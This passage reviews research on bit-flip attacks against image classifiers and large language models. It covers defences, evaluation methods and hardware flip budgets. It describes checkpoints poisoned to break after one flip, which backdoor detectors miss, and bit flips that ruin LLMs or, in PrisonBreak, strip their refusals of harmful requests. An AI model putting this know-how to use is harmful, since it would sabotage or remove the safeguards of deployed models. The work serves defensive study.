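Özdenizci and Legenstein summarize these gains as requiring up to 20 times as many flips as an undefended network and up to 5 times as many as a clustered one. The two figures come from different networks. With 8-bit weights, the longer code requires on average 19 times as many flips as no defence and three times as many as the stronger clustering penalty. With 4-bit weights, the shorter code requires 16 times as many flips as no defence and five times as many as clustering.

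The codes also lower clean accuracy less than strong clustering does. With 8 bits, the longer code lowers it by 2.7 percentage points, and the stronger clustering penalty lowers it by 7.2. The attack is easier to notice too, because accuracy on the other classes falls to about 51%.

But the number of flips needed varied widely between attacks. With the longer code and 8-bit weights, the standard deviation is 366 flips, more than twice the mean of 145. A few attacks probably needed very many flips, raising the average, so a typical attack may have needed far fewer than 145. The spread also makes it unclear whether the longer code is worth a larger final layer, since with 4-bit weights, attacks on the longer code needed fewer flips on average than attacks on the shorter one.

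Özdenizci and Legenstein trained their CIFAR networks from scratch, so those results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks with TA-LBF, the single-input attack on the final layer. In this table for ResNet-20, "others" means accuracy on the inputs that the attack did not target:

| Bits and defence | Clean accuracy | T-BFA flips | T-BFA others | TA-LBF flips | TA-LBF success | TA-LBF others |
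|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, none | 92.25% | 27.91 | 84.38% | 5.42 | 100% | 88.06% |
| 8-bit, clustering | 91.11% | 74.93 | 76.78% | 18.14 | 100% | 87.64% |
| 8-bit, 16-position code | 90.67% | 95.65 | 53.22% | 31.12 | 97.6% | 86.45% |
| 8-bit, 32-position code | 90.72% | 127.88 | 50.01% | 47.52 | 98.2% | 86.07% |
| 8-bit, 64-position code | 90.26% | 281.75 | 46.39% | 73.65 | 72.4% | 84.08% |
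| 4-bit, none | 91.87% | 27.91 | 80.70% | 5.41 | 100% | 87.88% |
| 4-bit, clustering | 90.72% | 71.96 | 74.21% | 16.75 | 100% | 87.50% |
| 4-bit, 16-position code | 89.97% | 97.11 | 53.73% | 22.91 | 96.9% | 85.24% |
| 4-bit, 32-position code | 89.83% | 138.23 | 51.34% | 34.81 | 98.2% | 83.41% |
| 4-bit, 64-position code | 89.29% | 278.48 | 45.27% | 66.20 | 87.2% | 83.27% |

T-BFA succeeded on more than 99% of the targeted images in every row. Against the 64-position code, it needed ten times as many bit flips and greatly reduced accuracy on the other classes. TA-LBF also needed many more flips but remained fairly stealthy, with accuracy on other inputs at 83% or higher.

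The TA-LBF results depend on how Özdenizci and Legenstein adapted the attack. Its original loss compares the scores of two separate class outputs, which a coded network doesn't have. They replaced it with the average binary cross-entropy over all $N$ outputs, which pushes every output towards the target class's code. Since changing just over a quarter of the outputs may be enough to change the answer, a loss based on the difference between the two classes' code scores might need fewer bit flips. The adapted attack matched the published results on CIFAR-10 but failed on their larger networks, so they report no TA-LBF results for CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

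For CIFAR-100, they used WideResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets. The two networks below have 8-bit weights, and WRN-28-8 is twice as wide as WRN-28-4:

| Network and defence | Clean accuracy | T-BFA flips | Success | Accuracy on other classes after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, none | 78.44% | 10.11 | 94.38% | 74.32% |
| WRN-28-4, clustering | 76.11% | 88.39 | 91.16% | 64.02% |
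| WRN-28-4, 128-position code | 75.43% | 121.43 | 94.38% | 62.12% |
| WRN-28-4, 256-position code | 71.72% | 143.63 | 94.87% | 53.77% |
| WRN-28-8, none | 80.22% | 16.14 | 94.86% | 77.33% |
| WRN-28-8, 128-position code | 77.25% | 323.11 | 94.38% | 59.88% |

Here the advantage over clustering is much smaller. An attacker needs 1.4 times as many flips against the 128-position code as against clustering. Doubling the code's length raises the number of flips needed by 18% but lowers clean accuracy by another 3.7 points. Widening the network works better than lengthening the code, if the developer has the resources to run a larger network. With the 128-position code, the wider network takes 323 flips to attack and is almost as accurate as the undefended narrower one.

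Özdenizci and Legenstein also combined a 16-position code with clustering on CIFAR-10. With 8-bit weights, T-BFA needed 113 flips instead of 96, but clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The 64-position code alone is a better choice, because T-BFA needed 282 flips and clean accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than with the 16-position code.

The Hadamard design matters more for larger problems. On ImageNet, random 1,024-position codes gave 65.7% clean accuracy and required 91.1 flips, compared with 72.7% and 121.2 for Hadamard codes. On CIFAR-10, random 64-position codes performed almost as well as Hadamard codes.

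Part of the measured gain may come from gradients being less useful to the attack. A tanh output near −1 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so its gradient is close to zero, but a jump of 128 steps in a weight could still reverse its sign. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the codes and the loss, but T-BFA still uses gradients to choose which bits to flip. Özdenizci and Legenstein note that adaptive attacks defeated earlier defences that used output codes against altered input images.

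Their attack experiments also cover only stealthy, targeted attacks. An attacker who wants to ruin overall accuracy would welcome the damage to other classes, so a developer worried about sabotage needs to test untargeted attacks separately. They tested random errors only in the final layer. With a 1,024-position code, ResNet-50 kept its clean accuracy when 30% of that layer's 16.8 million bits were wrong.

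### Checkpoints trained to be fragile

Fine-tuning starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a network's weights, which its producer may have deliberately made vulnerable to bit flips. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to work normally until an attacker flips about one bit, after which they misclassify a chosen image.

The attacker trains two versions of the network together. The bits $b$ belong to the version that the attacker releases, and $\hat{b}$ to the version that should exist after the flip:

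$$\min_{b,\hat{b}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(b,\hat{b}) + \lambda_1\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}(\hat{b}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}(b)\big) + \lambda_2\,\|b-\hat{b}\|_2^2 .$$

The clean loss keeps both versions accurate on ordinary images. The next two terms make the flipped version misclassify the chosen image and the released version classify it correctly. Since every bit is 0 or 1, the last term counts the bits that differ between the versions. A $\lambda_2$ of 30 usually reduces this number to one. The method changes only the final-layer weights for the image's true class and the attacker's chosen class.

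In 8-bit networks, the attack needed an average of 1.17 flips for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.02 for ResNet-34 on ImageNet. It succeeded for at least 99.5% of the chosen images. In each of eight settings, a detector designed to find backdoors flagged none of the 100 fragile networks, probably because the released version works normally until its bits are flipped.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning removes the weakness. They fine-tuned each released CIFAR-10 network for 5,000 iterations on 128 ordinary images, then tried the planted flips again. They also ran a version of T-BFA adapted to single images. The last three columns show how many flips it needed against the original network, the fragile one and the fine-tuned one:

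| Network | Planted flips still work | Original | Fragile | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 31.8% | 38.32 | 1.01 | 5.11 |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 51.3% | 8.75 | 1.01 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-18, 4-bit | 21.2% | 30.16 | 1.01 | 5.72 |
| VGG-16, 4-bit | 25.7% | 5.12 | 1.05 | 2.36 |

Fine-tuning usually disabled the planted flips but did not restore the original robustness. An attacker who could read the fine-tuned weights and search for new flips needed only about 1 to 6. More data or a hardening loss might remove more of the weakness, but these experiments used only ordinary fine-tuning. The developer would struggle to test for the remaining weakness because it affects one image that only the attacker knows.

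Replacing the final layer with a randomly initialised one, as output code matching does, should remove this particular trap, because all the planted changes are in that layer. An attacker who expected this could try to hide the weakness in an earlier layer. Dong and colleagues did not test the replacement, and they found no fully effective defence. They advise developers to use only checkpoints from trusted sources and to monitor networks once they are in use.

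## Attacking the hardened network to measure the gain

To test whether training worked, a developer attacks the hardened network and an ordinary one under the same conditions and compares the damage. The result depends heavily on the attack. BFA needed 541 flips to reduce a binary ResNet-20 to chance-level accuracy, but a targeted attack needed only about 35.

### Setting up a fair test

A fair test takes more work than running BFA once on each network:

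1. Train several ordinary networks and several hardened ones, changing only the random seed within each group. Use the same learning rate and other settings for both groups wherever the defence allows it.
2. Choose the attacker's goals and define success for each one in advance. They should include ruining overall accuracy, giving every input the same label, mislabelling one class and mislabelling a single input.
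3. Run several different searches for each goal, including one adapted to the defence.
4. Restart each search many times with different sample images, and measure the damage on images that the search did not use.
5. Let each search run far past the point where the ordinary network fails. Record runs that never succeed instead of dropping them.
6. For each goal, report the lowest number of flips that any search needed and the highest error within each flip budget. Give the clean error beside both.

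The lowest flip count matters more than the average because an attacker with a copy of the weights can repeat the search many times and carry out only the smallest set of flips. When Park and colleagues ran ZeBRA, their attack that uses artificial images, 40 times against a ResNet-20, it needed 12 flips on average but only 8 in the best run. More restarts tend to lower the minimum, so both networks should be attacked with the same number of restarts.

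Choosing the flips and measuring their success require separate images, because a search can find flips that work only on the images it used. When Rakin and colleagues tested T-BFA on single classes in CIFAR-10, they used 500 images of the attacked class to choose the flips and another 500 to measure success.

### How much the count varies by chance

Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 five times each on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They attacked every network five times with BFA and averaged the counts. This table gives the lowest and highest of the five averages for several levels of damage:

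| Accuracy the attack had to reach | ResNet-20, lowest | ResNet-20, highest | VGG-11, lowest | VGG-11, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 | 27.4 | 42.6 | 113.2 |

None of these networks had a defence. If a developer happened to use the weakest ResNet-20 as the ordinary network and the strongest as the hardened one, the test would show a 3.9-fold gain that didn't come from any defence.

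Most of the flips come at the end of the attack and do little extra harm. The strongest VGG-11 dropped to 25% accuracy after about 20 flips, then took another 94 to reach 11%. Hector and colleagues therefore recommend either fixing the number of flips or measuring several levels of damage. Stopping at 50% accuracy narrows the gap between the weakest and strongest VGG-11 from a factor of 2.7 to 1.4. It helps less with ResNet-20, where the factor falls from 3.9 to 2.8.

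The choice of attack images adds more noise. In 50 BFA runs on an 8-bit ResNet-20, Park and colleagues measured an average of 30.3 flips and a standard deviation of 15.4. If a developer attacks two equally robust networks five times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{15.4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 9.7 \text{ flips}.$$

Differences of up to twice that size often arise by chance, so a measured gain below about 1.6 times could be luck. With 50 runs on each network, this threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Both thresholds are probably too low, because Park and colleagues stopped each run at 50 flips, which cut the longest runs short.

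Training settings can also change the flip count. For a fully connected network on MNIST, changing the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the count by about 45. Random bit error training effectively doubles the learning rate, so a developer who compares it with ordinary training at the original rate may mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the bit errors.

An unusually weak ordinary network can also inflate the gain. Hector and colleagues noticed that He and colleagues' 2020 paper gives two average flip counts for breaking the same VGG-11, 56.6 in one experiment and 16.4 in another, and their own tests agreed with the higher figure. The trained VGG-11 in the public repository fails after 10 flips. In each of its layers, one weight has an absolute value close to 3 and all the others are near zero, so flipping the top bit of any weight shifts it by about 3. If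 the published gain of 480.1 times for VGG-11 is based on 16.4 flips, using 56.6 instead would reduce it to about 139 times.

### What later attacks did to hardened networks

Since 2020, researchers have tested hardened networks with attacks that pursue several goals. *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the single-image attack TA-LBF. The trojan attacks TBT and TSA combine bit flips with a trigger, a small patch that makes the network give the attacker's label to any image that contains it. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* introduced TSA and compared it with the older TBT.

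The table collects average flip counts. "Before" refers to an ordinary network, with 8-bit weights except in the ZeBRA row, which pools several bit widths. The ResNet-20s classify CIFAR-10 images and the ResNet-18s classify ImageNet:

| Goal and attack | Network and hardening | Flips before | Flips after | Success after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin accuracy (BFA) | ResNet-20, binary | 28 | 541 | Chance-level accuracy |
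| Ruin accuracy without real images (ZeBRA) | ResNet-20, clustering | 11.6 | 22.4 | Chance-level accuracy |
| Give every image one label (T-BFA) | ResNet-20, clustering | 5.2 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Give every image one label (T-BFA) | ResNet-20, binary | 5.2 | 35.5 | 100% |
| Relabel one class (T-BFA) | ResNet-20, clustering | 4.4 | 3.0 | 100% |
| Relabel one class (T-BFA) | ResNet-20, binary | 4.4 | 17 | 100% |
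| Relabel one class stealthily (T-BFA) | ResNet-20, clustering | 3.6 | 8.6 | 97.8% |
| Relabel one class stealthily (T-BFA) | ResNet-20, binary | 3.6 | 16 | 98.4% |
| Relabel one image (TA-LBF) | ResNet-20, clustering | 5.6 | 18.9 | 100% |
| Relabel one image (TA-LBF) | ResNet-18, clustering | 7.4 | 51.1 | 100% |
| Relabel images with a trigger (TBT) | ResNet-20, clustering | 246.7 | 254.2 | 52.3% |
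| Relabel images with a trigger (TSA) | ResNet-20, clustering | 4.5 | 9.9 | 92.1% |
| Relabel images with a trigger (TSA) | ResNet-18, clustering | 3.4 | 63.6 | 99.9% |

In the first row, dividing 541 by 28 gives 19.3, exactly the headline factor for ResNet-20, which supports attributing that gain to binarization.

The twofold and fivefold gains that Rakin and colleagues report against T-BFA apply only to the stealthy attack. Clustering made almost no difference against the attack that tries to give every image the same label. The attack that relabels one class without regard for the others needed slightly fewer flips after clustering, but the difference of 1.4 could easily be due to chance.

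A flip count needs a success rate beside it. Clustering raised the number of bits TBT flipped by only 3% but cut its success rate from 97.3% to 52.3%, so the count alone would make the defence look like a failure. Most of that protection disappears against an attack that has the same goal but a better search. *Versatile Weight Attack* tested TBT and one such attack, TSA, on a clustered ResNet-20, with TBT settings that differed from those behind the figures above. TBT flipped 125 bits and succeeded on 41% of images, while TSA flipped about 10 and succeeded on 92%.

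Success rates can also be misleading. Against the clustered ResNet-18, TBT made the network assign the chosen label to 100% of images with the trigger, but accuracy on images without it fell to 0.1%, which the network's operator would have noticed immediately. TSA was harder to notice, but it still lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 56.8%, compared with a drop of only 0.05 percentage points on the ordinary ResNet-18.

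The sevenfold gain against TA-LBF on ImageNet may be overstated. The attack limits the number of flips and doubles the limit if it fails. Bai and colleagues started with a limit of 5 flips for the ordinary ResNet-18 but 50 for the clustered one, where the attack used 51.1 flips on average. A lower starting limit might have led to a successful set of 20 or 30 flips. On CIFAR-10, they started at 5 for both networks, so the 3.4-fold gain is more trustworthy.

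They also varied the clustering coefficient on CIFAR-10, which shows how differently three attacks can rate the same networks:

| Coefficient λ | Clean accuracy | TA-LBF flips | T-BFA flips | TBT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 97.3% |
| 0.0005 | 91.42% | 13.5 | 31.0 | 66.1% |
| 0.001 | 91.01% | 18.9 | 45.5 | 52.3% |
| 0.005 | 88.03% | 25.5 | 61.7 | 12.7% |
| 0.01 | 85.65% | 24.6 | 55.5 | 10.1% |

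At a coefficient of 0.01, TBT almost always fails, but TA-LBF still succeeds every time and needs slightly fewer flips than at 0.005. Even before any attack, the network trained at 0.01 makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one. A developer who tested only TBT would still choose this coefficient. At 0.001, TA-LBF needs about three quarters of its highest flip count, and the hardening lowers accuracy by only 1.15 percentage points.

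Flip counts vary widely between papers, even for the same attack and type of network. For the stealthy version of T-BFA on an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-20, Rakin and colleagues report 3.6 flips, Bai and colleagues 9.9, and Özdenizci and Legenstein 27.9. With clustering, the counts rise to 8.6, 45.5 and 74.9, which are gains of 2.4, 4.6 and 2.7 times. The gains vary less than the counts, so a developer should always remeasure the ordinary network instead of taking its count from a paper.

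Rakin and colleagues also attacked ResNet-20s trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which, unlike bit flips, makes small changes to many weights. The non-stealthy attacks needed one or two extra flips, and fewer than eight in total. Training on altered images, a standard defence against adversarial inputs, made the network easier to attack with bit flips.

### Why the gain changes with the goal

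On CIFAR-10, giving every image the same label reduces accuracy to 10%, because one image in ten belongs to that class. The attack therefore reduces accuracy as much as BFA does, but it needs only 5.2 flips instead of 28 on the ordinary ResNet-20, and 35.5 instead of 541 on the binary one. Under the best attack on each network, binarization multiplies the number of flips needed by 6.8, about a third of the gain measured with BFA alone.

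BFA and T-BFA damage different parts of the network. When Hector and colleagues ran BFA on ResNet-20, half of its flips were in the first convolutional layer and the six layers after it, and those flips caused 73% of the damage. Fewer than 5% were in the final layer. T-BFA's attack on all images made more than 90% of its flips in the final layer. A defence that stops errors in the early layers from growing would do well against BFA but leave the final layer almost as easy to attack as before.

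A few large increases to the weights in one class's row of a ResNet's final layer can make the network give every image that class's label. The inputs to this layer are never negative, so increasing a weight in the row raises the class's score, or leaves it unchanged, for every image. BFA does not search for these changes, because it selects flips only to raise the loss on the correct labels. Once most answers are wrong, it can keep raising the loss by making the network more confident in its wrong answers, which uses up flips without lowering accuracy.

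Protecting the final layer alone does not stop T-BFA, because the search moves to the next weakest place. When Rakin and colleagues prevented all flips in the final layer, every version of the attack still succeeded with fewer than 30 additional flips elsewhere. That is a useful gain when the original attack needs about five flips.

A search can also work poorly on one type of network. Hector and colleagues report that standard BFA can perform much worse on fully connected networks than a very simple variation of it. Such a network would look robust to anyone who ran only the standard version. The same problem can arise after hardening, because training changes which layers have large gradients, and BFA uses gradients to choose which bits to flip.

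### How many flips an attacker can make

Hardening prevents an attack only if the attack then needs more bit flips than the attacker can physically make. Published demonstrations give some idea of how many flips are possible, but they rarely establish a maximum, because an attacker stops after reaching the goal.

Rakin and colleagues carried out T-BFA with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory. Two flips made a ResNet-20 give the same label to 88.9% of images, and two flips stealthily relabelled one class in VGG-11. Relabelling one class in MobileNetV2 took 11 flips. The hammering took less than 30 seconds, after an earlier scan for vulnerable memory cells. They argue that even the 36 flips needed against a binary network are practical, but they base this on other hardware studies, since their own demonstrations used at most 11.

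GPUHammer's eight flips suggest that an attacker can flip a similar number of bits on graphics cards, and since GPUThor works despite error correction, developers can no longer rely on that protection to rule out flips. However, the attacker can't freely choose which bits to flip. Only some memory cells are vulnerable, and each tends to flip in one direction, so a harmful weight bit has to end up in a suitable cell. The searches in the table ignore this restriction, so a real attack may need more flips than the table shows.

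The backdoor attack in *Don't Knock!*, which clustering failed to stop, can flip only about one bit per memory page, so its budget depends on the size of the network. A page usually holds 4,096 bytes, so the number of pages follows from the number of weights and the bits used for each:

| Network | Bits per weight | Pages, and so the most flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (0.27 million weights) | 8 | 66 |
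| ResNet-20 | 1 | 9 |
| ResNet-18 (11.7 million weights) | 8 | About 2,860 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | About 360 |

On ResNet-20, binarization raises the number of flips needed to give every image the same label from 5.2 to 35.5 and lowers the number available from 66 to 9. The ordinary network is therefore easy to attack, but on the binary one too few flips are available for the attack to succeed. A binary ResNet-18 has about 40 times as many pages as a binary ResNet-20, so the page limit alone protects it much less.

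Whether a fivefold gain stops an attack depends on how many bits the attacker can flip. Suppose hardening an 8-bit ResNet-20 raises the number of flips the same attack needs from 5.2 to 26. An attacker who can make 11 flips, the largest number in the DDR3 demonstrations, could break the ordinary network but not the hardened one. An attacker whose only limit is one flip per page could make 66 and would break both. Against this second attacker, hardening would only make the attack slower and perhaps easier to detect.

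These comparisons use averages, which can make a hardened network look safer than it is. If 1 search in 20 finds a set of 11 flips, the first attacker can also succeed by repeating the search. The developer should compare the budget with the lowest flip count found and leave a margin for searches that nobody has tried.

In published results, clustering raised the average number of flips TSA needed on ResNet-18 from 3.4 to 63.6, well above the budgets of 8 flips seen on a graphics card and 11 on DDR3 memory. On ResNet-20, it raised the average from 4.5 to 9.9, which is above the graphics card budget but below the DDR3 one.

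## Checking what a single flip does to a large language model

One well-chosen bit flip can reduce a large language model's accuracy to zero. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) demonstrated this on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. By comparison, BFA needs about a dozen flips to ruin an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Other attacks use more flips but leave the output readable, or change only the answers the attacker has chosen. A developer who wants to harden a language model should first measure both kinds of damage in the number format the finished model will use.

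### Flips in floating-point weights

Many language models run with 16-bit floating-point weights, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign $s$, several bits hold an exponent $e$, and the rest hold a fraction $m$. With $F$ fraction bits, an ordinary weight is

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-b} \times \left(1+\frac{m}{2^F}\right),$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset that allows for numbers smaller than 1. The bfloat16 format has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and an offset of 127. Half precision, or FP16, has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and an offset of 15.

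Take a weight of $2^{-7}$, or about 0.008. Flipping its top exponent bit has these effects:

| Format | Exponent bits before | Exponent bits after | Weight after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 01111000 (120) | 11111000 (248) | $2^{121}$, about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ |
| FP16 | 01000 (8) | 11000 (24) | $2^{9}$, or 512 |

In both bfloat16 and FP16, the top exponent bit is 0 for every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights in a language model. Flipping that bit multiplies an ordinary weight by $2^{128}$ in bfloat16 and by 65,536 in FP16.

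Keeping the weights small therefore does not protect against this flip. A bfloat16 weight clipped to 0.05 still becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$, and a weight of zero becomes 2.

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a paper on targeted attacks, describes the result of such a flip as infinity. That is correct only for a weight of exactly 1 or −1. Weights with magnitudes between 1 and 2 become "not a number", a code for invalid results, and weights with magnitudes below 1 become very large but finite.

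Flipping any of the remaining bits has much less effect. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.008 into −0.008, and flipping the lowest fraction bit of a bfloat16 weight changes it by less than 1%. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) measured the difference by flipping bits in FP16 calculations, not in stored weights, while a model processed its prompt. A Phi model answering yes-or-no questions had an accuracy of 62.79% when the top exponent bit was flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% when bits in other positions were flipped.

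### Integer weights and their scale factors

A bit flip in an 8-bit integer (INT8) weight changes it by at most 128 quantization steps. This is about the size of the layer's largest weight, and far less than $10^{36}$.

Guo and colleagues conclude that INT8 is more robust than bfloat16, whereas *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating flipped bits, argues that quantization amplifies faults because each weight has fewer bits. The two claims partly concern different flips. A random flip is twice as likely to hit the top bit of an INT8 weight (one in eight) as the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 weight (one in sixteen), but the worst possible flip is far larger in bfloat16. *BitFlipScope* tested only an 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B, so its experiments do not compare the formats.

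The limit of 128 steps also assumes that the step size stays intact. Papers on language models usually call the step size a scale factor, and many formats store it as a floating-point number shared by a group of weights. Suppose 64 integer weights share an FP16 scale factor of $2^{-7}$. If its top exponent bit flips, the scale factor becomes 512, which multiplies all 64 weights by 65,536. A weight stored as the integer 3 changes from 0.023 to 1,536.

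*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) measures this difference by flipping single bits in weights, scale factors and the seeds from which a compressed format rebuilds its weights, and counting how many weights change. Attackers have already used scale factors against vision transformers, image models with a design similar to that of language models. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), a paper on defending language models, cites one such attack from 2025. The attacks on language models described below do not report separate results for scale factors, so their INT8 counts may not reflect an easier target.

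### How one wrong number spreads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. An error from an early layer therefore stays in the list that later layers read, unless one of them happens to cancel it.

Normalization can make the damage worse. A typical normalization layer divides a list of numbers by its root mean square. If the list has 4,096 numbers of size 1, this changes nothing. If an error raises one of them to 10,000, the root mean square rises to about 156 and the other 4,095 numbers shrink to about 0.006, so the next layer receives almost none of the information they carried.

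Even a modest change to a weight can cause a large output error because a few of the activations passed between a language model's layers are far larger than the rest. A layer multiplies weights by activations, so shifting a weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1 if the activation is 1 but by 50 if it is 500. In integer formats, outlier weights add to the risk by enlarging the step size, so a flipped bit changes a weight by more.

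The locations of the most harmful bits fit this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Guo and colleagues found many of them in the second layer's down-projection matrix, which writes directly to the residual stream. When they excluded that matrix, they still found 18 flips that each ruined the model, mostly in the first layer's down-projection. But in Gemma3-12B the harmful bits clustered in layers 11 to 17, so protecting the first few layers would not work for every model. The experiment did not vary the activations, so it does not prove that outliers cause the weakness.

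Attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, can carry an error further. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped one exponent bit in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The damaged expert processed just 4.14% of the tokens in their example and none of the first several tokens of the answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. The expert had processed part of the prompt, and the researchers suggest that attention carried the corrupted information into the answer.

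### Collapse after one or two flips

Guo and colleagues tested their single-flip attack on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. They allowed only flips that kept the weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer. This avoided the enormous values that an exponent flip can produce, so a check for out-of-range weights would not detect the attack.

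In bfloat16, one flip reduced accuracy to 0% for all seven models on both tests. When the attack could change only INT8 weights, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of the 14 cases, and the other three took 3, 5 and 7 flips. When the attack could also change the normalization weights and other parameters that remain in bfloat16 in the quantized models, one flip was enough in every case.

The formats differ more in how many different single flips work. For each model, the attack shortlisted 100 candidates and tested them separately. The table shows how many reduced MMLU accuracy below the chance level of 25%:

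| Model | bfloat16 | INT8 weights only | INT8 weights and remaining bfloat16 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |

An attacker can't flip every memory cell, so a physical attack is easier when more of the possible flips are harmful. INT8 weights have fewer harmful flips, which gives some protection, even though a single flip is usually enough to damage the model. For Gemma3-12B, that protection depends on keeping the bfloat16 parameters safe as well.

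These results are the best of three runs, which is a reasonable way to test an attacker who can repeat the search. Each accuracy figure comes from only 100 questions, so a true accuracy of 2% or 3% could appear as zero. The damage also extends beyond the questions used in the search. A flip chosen on MMLU reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 83% to 41% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. Guessing on ARC-Easy gives about 25%, so the damaged model still performed better than chance on that test.

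Galil and colleagues obtained similar collapses by flipping only sign bits. A sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, so they targeted large weights, without using any training data. They tested three reasoning models on 50 maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy before | Chosen sign flips | Accuracy after | Random sign flips | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 0% | 27 | 70% |
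| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4 | 4% | 100 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94% | 17 | 0% | 100 | 92% |

As with image classifiers, which bits are flipped matters much more than how many. Guo and colleagues' attack reduced Qwen-1.8B's accuracy on SST-2 to 0% with one flip. An earlier attack that they used for comparison flipped 500 sign bits in the same model and left its accuracy at 94%, which on its own seemed to show that language models were robust.

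Exponent flips do more damage. Flipping one chosen top exponent bit in the first five blocks of layers reduced the score of each of the three reasoning models to 0%, and one random flip of this kind lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 6%. An accidental memory error could therefore also do serious damage, although one random flip is not enough to show how often this would happen.

Galil and colleagues also tested 48 ImageNet classifiers, and ten chosen sign flips removed more than 60% of the original accuracy in 43 of them. Whether sign or exponent flips did more harm depended on the model. Ten exponent flips removed 37% of EfficientNet-B0's accuracy, compared with 96% for ten sign flips, but exponent flips did more harm in ResNet-18. The individual figures need some caution because the paper's tables list ResNet-50's loss after eight sign flips as 40.8% in one place and 99.7% in another.

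They report that ten flips also removed 96.5% of the accuracy of a binary ResNet-18, far fewer than the 541 flips that BFA needed against a binary ResNet-20. If this is correct, tests with BFA greatly overestimated the benefit of binarization. The result needs an independent check, because choosing weights by magnitude should not work well in a network where all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude.

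The weakest evidence that a single flip can break a model comes from Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*. They attacked models in .gguf files, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, and report that one flip can cause factual errors, poor reasoning or harmful answers. In their most alarming example, a model argued for the extermination of humanity after the prompt asked it to explain why humanity ought to be exterminated. They claim a fall in accuracy from 73.5% to 0% in the abstract but report no matching result in the experiments. They also do not say whether the flipped bit belonged to one weight or to a scale factor shared by many.

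### Readable errors and chosen answers

An operator could easily notice a collapsed model by checking whether its output makes sense. After four sign flips, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated "I am a student" instead of solving maths problems.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, designed an attack to get past that check. It lowers the probability of the important words in correct answers while trying to keep the text fluent. They used 50 flips on INT8 models and 100 on models with 4-bit floating-point weights (FP4). For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

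| Measure | INT8 before | INT8 after 50 flips | FP4 before | FP4 after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 65.7% | 7.6% | 63.4% | 4.2% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 74.8% | 12.6% | 67.6% | 8.3% |
| Naturalness on GSM8K, out of 100 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Perplexity | 19.5 | 60.4 | 20.7 | 152.9 |

TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The output here is much closer to normal language than under an earlier attack that ignored fluency, which raised the INT8 model's perplexity to about 550,000.

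The naturalness scores make the attack look stealthier than it is. GPT-4o assigned them under instructions to be very lenient, and even meaningless text could score 60 to 80 if it contained recognizable phrases. Some answers were false but convincing, such as naming Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain, but others made little sense. When asked for the boiling point of water, the damaged model replied that it was looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. The attack evades a filter for gibberish, but any routine benchmark would reveal the loss of accuracy.

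An attack is harder to detect when it leaves most answers correct. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, PrisonBreak, in which three bit flips reduced Llama-2-7B's refusals of harmful requests by 86% while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on harmless tasks.

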